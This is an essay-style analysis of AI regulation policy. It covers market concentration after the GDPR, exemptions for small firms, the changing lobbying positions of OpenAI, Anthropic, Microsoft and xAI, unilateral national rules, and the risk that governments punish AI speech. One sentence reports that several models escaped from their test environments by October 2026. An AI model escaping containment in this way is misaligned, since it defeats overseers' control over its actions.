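Something like this happened after the GDPR took effect. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg (2023) found that websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers within a week. They were more likely to keep the largest suppliers, such as Google, so concentration in that market rose by 17%. Most of the effect had disappeared by the end of 2018, but it lasted in advertising. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes a report's broader concern that accumulated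 regulation raises costs and makes it harder for new firms to enter a market.

Legislators usually respond with exemptions, such as California's revenue threshold and the EU's simpler paperwork for small firms. The German AI Association complained in a position paper (KIBV, 2026) that the original AI Act's support for innovation left out somewhat larger companies. It called several of the proposed amendments, including the delay to the high-risk duties, "meaningful steps".

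Exemptions also have drawbacks. A biased program harms an applicant just as much if a small firm made it, and a company close to a threshold has a reason to stay below it. Exemptions make more sense for paperwork than for tests, because a small firm can write a shorter manual without making its product more dangerous.

Rules on large developers can also help small companies. A start-up that builds on someone else's language model cannot test the training data, so it benefits if the law makes the supplier share information. Without such a law, the supplier can refuse and may use its contract to leave the start-up responsible for any harm.

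Large companies have a mixed record on binding rules, though one would expect them to welcome rules that reliably protected them. New York dropped its audit requirement after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. Illinois faced a "fierce tech lobby" over its own audits, but Anthropic and OpenAI were not part of it. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* describes SB 53 as the end of a years-long lobbying battle.

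### What large developers have requested and opposed

Some large developers have asked for binding rules and fought others, sometimes within a year or two.

| Developer | Asked for or supported | Opposed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Licences for the most powerful models (2023); mandatory incident reports in Australia (2026) | Classing its GPT-3 model as high-risk in the EU (2022); SB 1047 (2024); government approval before release (2025) |
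| Anthropic | SB 53 (2025) | The first version of SB 1047 (2024) |
| Microsoft | Licences for the most powerful models (2023); government tests before release (2026) | State AI laws, through support for a federal ban on them (2025) |
| xAI | SB 1047, which its owner Elon Musk backed (2024) | Most of the EU's code of practice (2025); Colorado's discrimination law (2026) |

OpenAI changed its position most clearly. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models. OpenAI later opposed SB 1047, partly because it thought Congress should regulate frontier models instead of the states. At another Senate hearing in May 2025, Altman said that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous".

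Anthropic objected to the first draft of SB 1047, but said after amendments that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. In 2025 it endorsed SB 53, which required many things the company already did. Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. The *Financial Times* reported in June 2025 that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had urged the Senate to adopt the ten-year ban on state AI laws.

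By October 2026, after several models had escaped from their test environments, AI leaders were "begging Congress and the White House to step in", in the words of the Hoover Institution's *The Regulatory State(s)* (2026). A company may want a federal law because it fears an accident, expects the law to replace stricter state ones, or both. In June the R Street Institute's *AI Preemption in Exchange for Unconstitutional Online Safety Bills* (2026) had cited press reports of a possible bargain in which large technology firms would support a package of online safety bills and the White House would help override some state and local AI rules. The think tank, which favours light regulation, advised the firms to refuse.

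Developers have mostly supported rules that resemble their existing practice or that bind their competitors equally. They have been less willing to accept liability for harm or a regulator that can refuse a release. A company's position on a particular bill is therefore much better evidence of what it will accept than a general request for regulation.

### Whether one country can act alone

Governments that regulate first may lose products. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) cites Meta, which declined to release an advanced model in the EU and blamed regulatory uncertainty. But when Meta announced this in July 2024, its main complaint was about the use of Europeans' data for training, which privacy law governs. Meta still planned to release the model in Britain, whose privacy law is almost the same, so how regulators apply a law may matter as much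 as its text.

Some products that companies withhold because of regulation are only delayed. Apple held back its AI features from European iPhones in 2024, citing the EU's competition rules for digital markets, and released them the following spring. A delay of several months harms customers, but often less than people would expect from the announcement of a withdrawal.

A large market can also spread its rules abroad, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the "Brussels effect". It is strongest when a company cannot afford to leave the market and finds it cheaper to make one product for everyone. A safety test on a frontier model fits this description because the developer trains the model once and the test results apply in every country, whereas an employer can show job applicants a required notice in Paris and omit it in Sydney.

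Some Americans object to this influence. Reason's *California wants to write America's AI rules* (2026) warned in September that proposals before an expert panel convened by Governor Newsom, including "kill switches", could spread across the country. Patrick McLaughlin of the Hoover Institution compares 50 sets of state rules to the tolls that slowed shipping on the Rhine in medieval Germany. The comparison is weaker when states adopt similar rules, and New York and Illinois copied much of California's law. A single national statute would remove the problem.

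Smaller countries have less influence. The Productivity Commission thinks Australia should usually be a "regulation taker" that keeps its rules consistent with those of larger markets, because the country imports most of its AI. But the Commission found no consensus to follow. At the end of 2025, jurisdictions with broad AI laws produced about 35% of OECD members' economic output, and jurisdictions that had passed no AI-specific law produced 49%. Davis and his co-authors reply that Australians cannot count on rules made elsewhere to protect them. For example, the EU's rules on hiring software give an applicant in Melbourne no right to an explanation.

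The most common argument in the United States against unilateral rules is that if American developers slow down, Chinese ones will overtake them and the world will be no safer. China also regulates its AI industry, but its chatbot tests mostly concern content and don't cover models for internal use, so they may slow Chinese frontier research very little.

The strength of the argument that binding rules would help China in the AI race depends on what the rules require. A rule that takes five people a few months to comply with will not decide the race, but a ban might. To answer the argument, supporters of the pause that Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar have proposed would need either a similar commitment from China or a reason to think that a pause in one country makes everyone safer.

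The case for a country acting alone is stronger for high-risk uses such as hiring, because it can protect its own job applicants whatever its neighbours do. Domestic rules cannot protect it from an epidemic that begins abroad with the help of a foreign model, although stricter rules would still reduce the chance that one of its own companies causes an epidemic.

### The power to punish speech

Civil libertarians worry that officials could abuse their powers over AI companies. In *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, Londono (2026) argues that the US government's power to sanction frontier developers has few clear limits and so endangers constitutionally protected speech. For example, if a chatbot gave unflattering answers about a president, an official who can cancel the developer's contracts or take its model off the market could punish the company and cite safety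 as the reason. The R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar "Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act" is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) raises a related objection to government control of computing and AI.

China's safety tests for chatbots also serve as censorship, because they penalise answers that harm the national image. The United States has nothing comparable, but a 2025 order on government purchases requires officials to decide which language models count as ideologically neutral.

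The law firm Akerman answers that disclosure laws avoid most of this danger. It compares the Illinois law to the rules on selling shares, which require a company to describe its risks and let investors judge for themselves. The state does not decide which models or answers are good. Akerman contrasts this with Colorado's original act, which it says tried to tell developers what their models should say or do. Supporters of that act would reply that a ban on discriminatory hiring decisions regulates conduct, even when a computer expresses the decision in words.

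American courts sometimes block disclosure laws. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation. The court held that the state was probably compelling the companies to speak on controversial subjects. A duty to publish the results of a hacking test is easier to defend than a duty to say how much catastrophic risk is acceptable, because test results are factual and a judgment about acceptable risk is closer to an opinion.

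The objection is strongest against emergency powers like those ARI wants. If officials must first persuade a judge, they will find it harder to punish a company for its speech, but they may also act too late to stop a dangerous model. A legislature could let officials suspend a model for a few days on narrow, written grounds and require a court's approval for any longer suspension.
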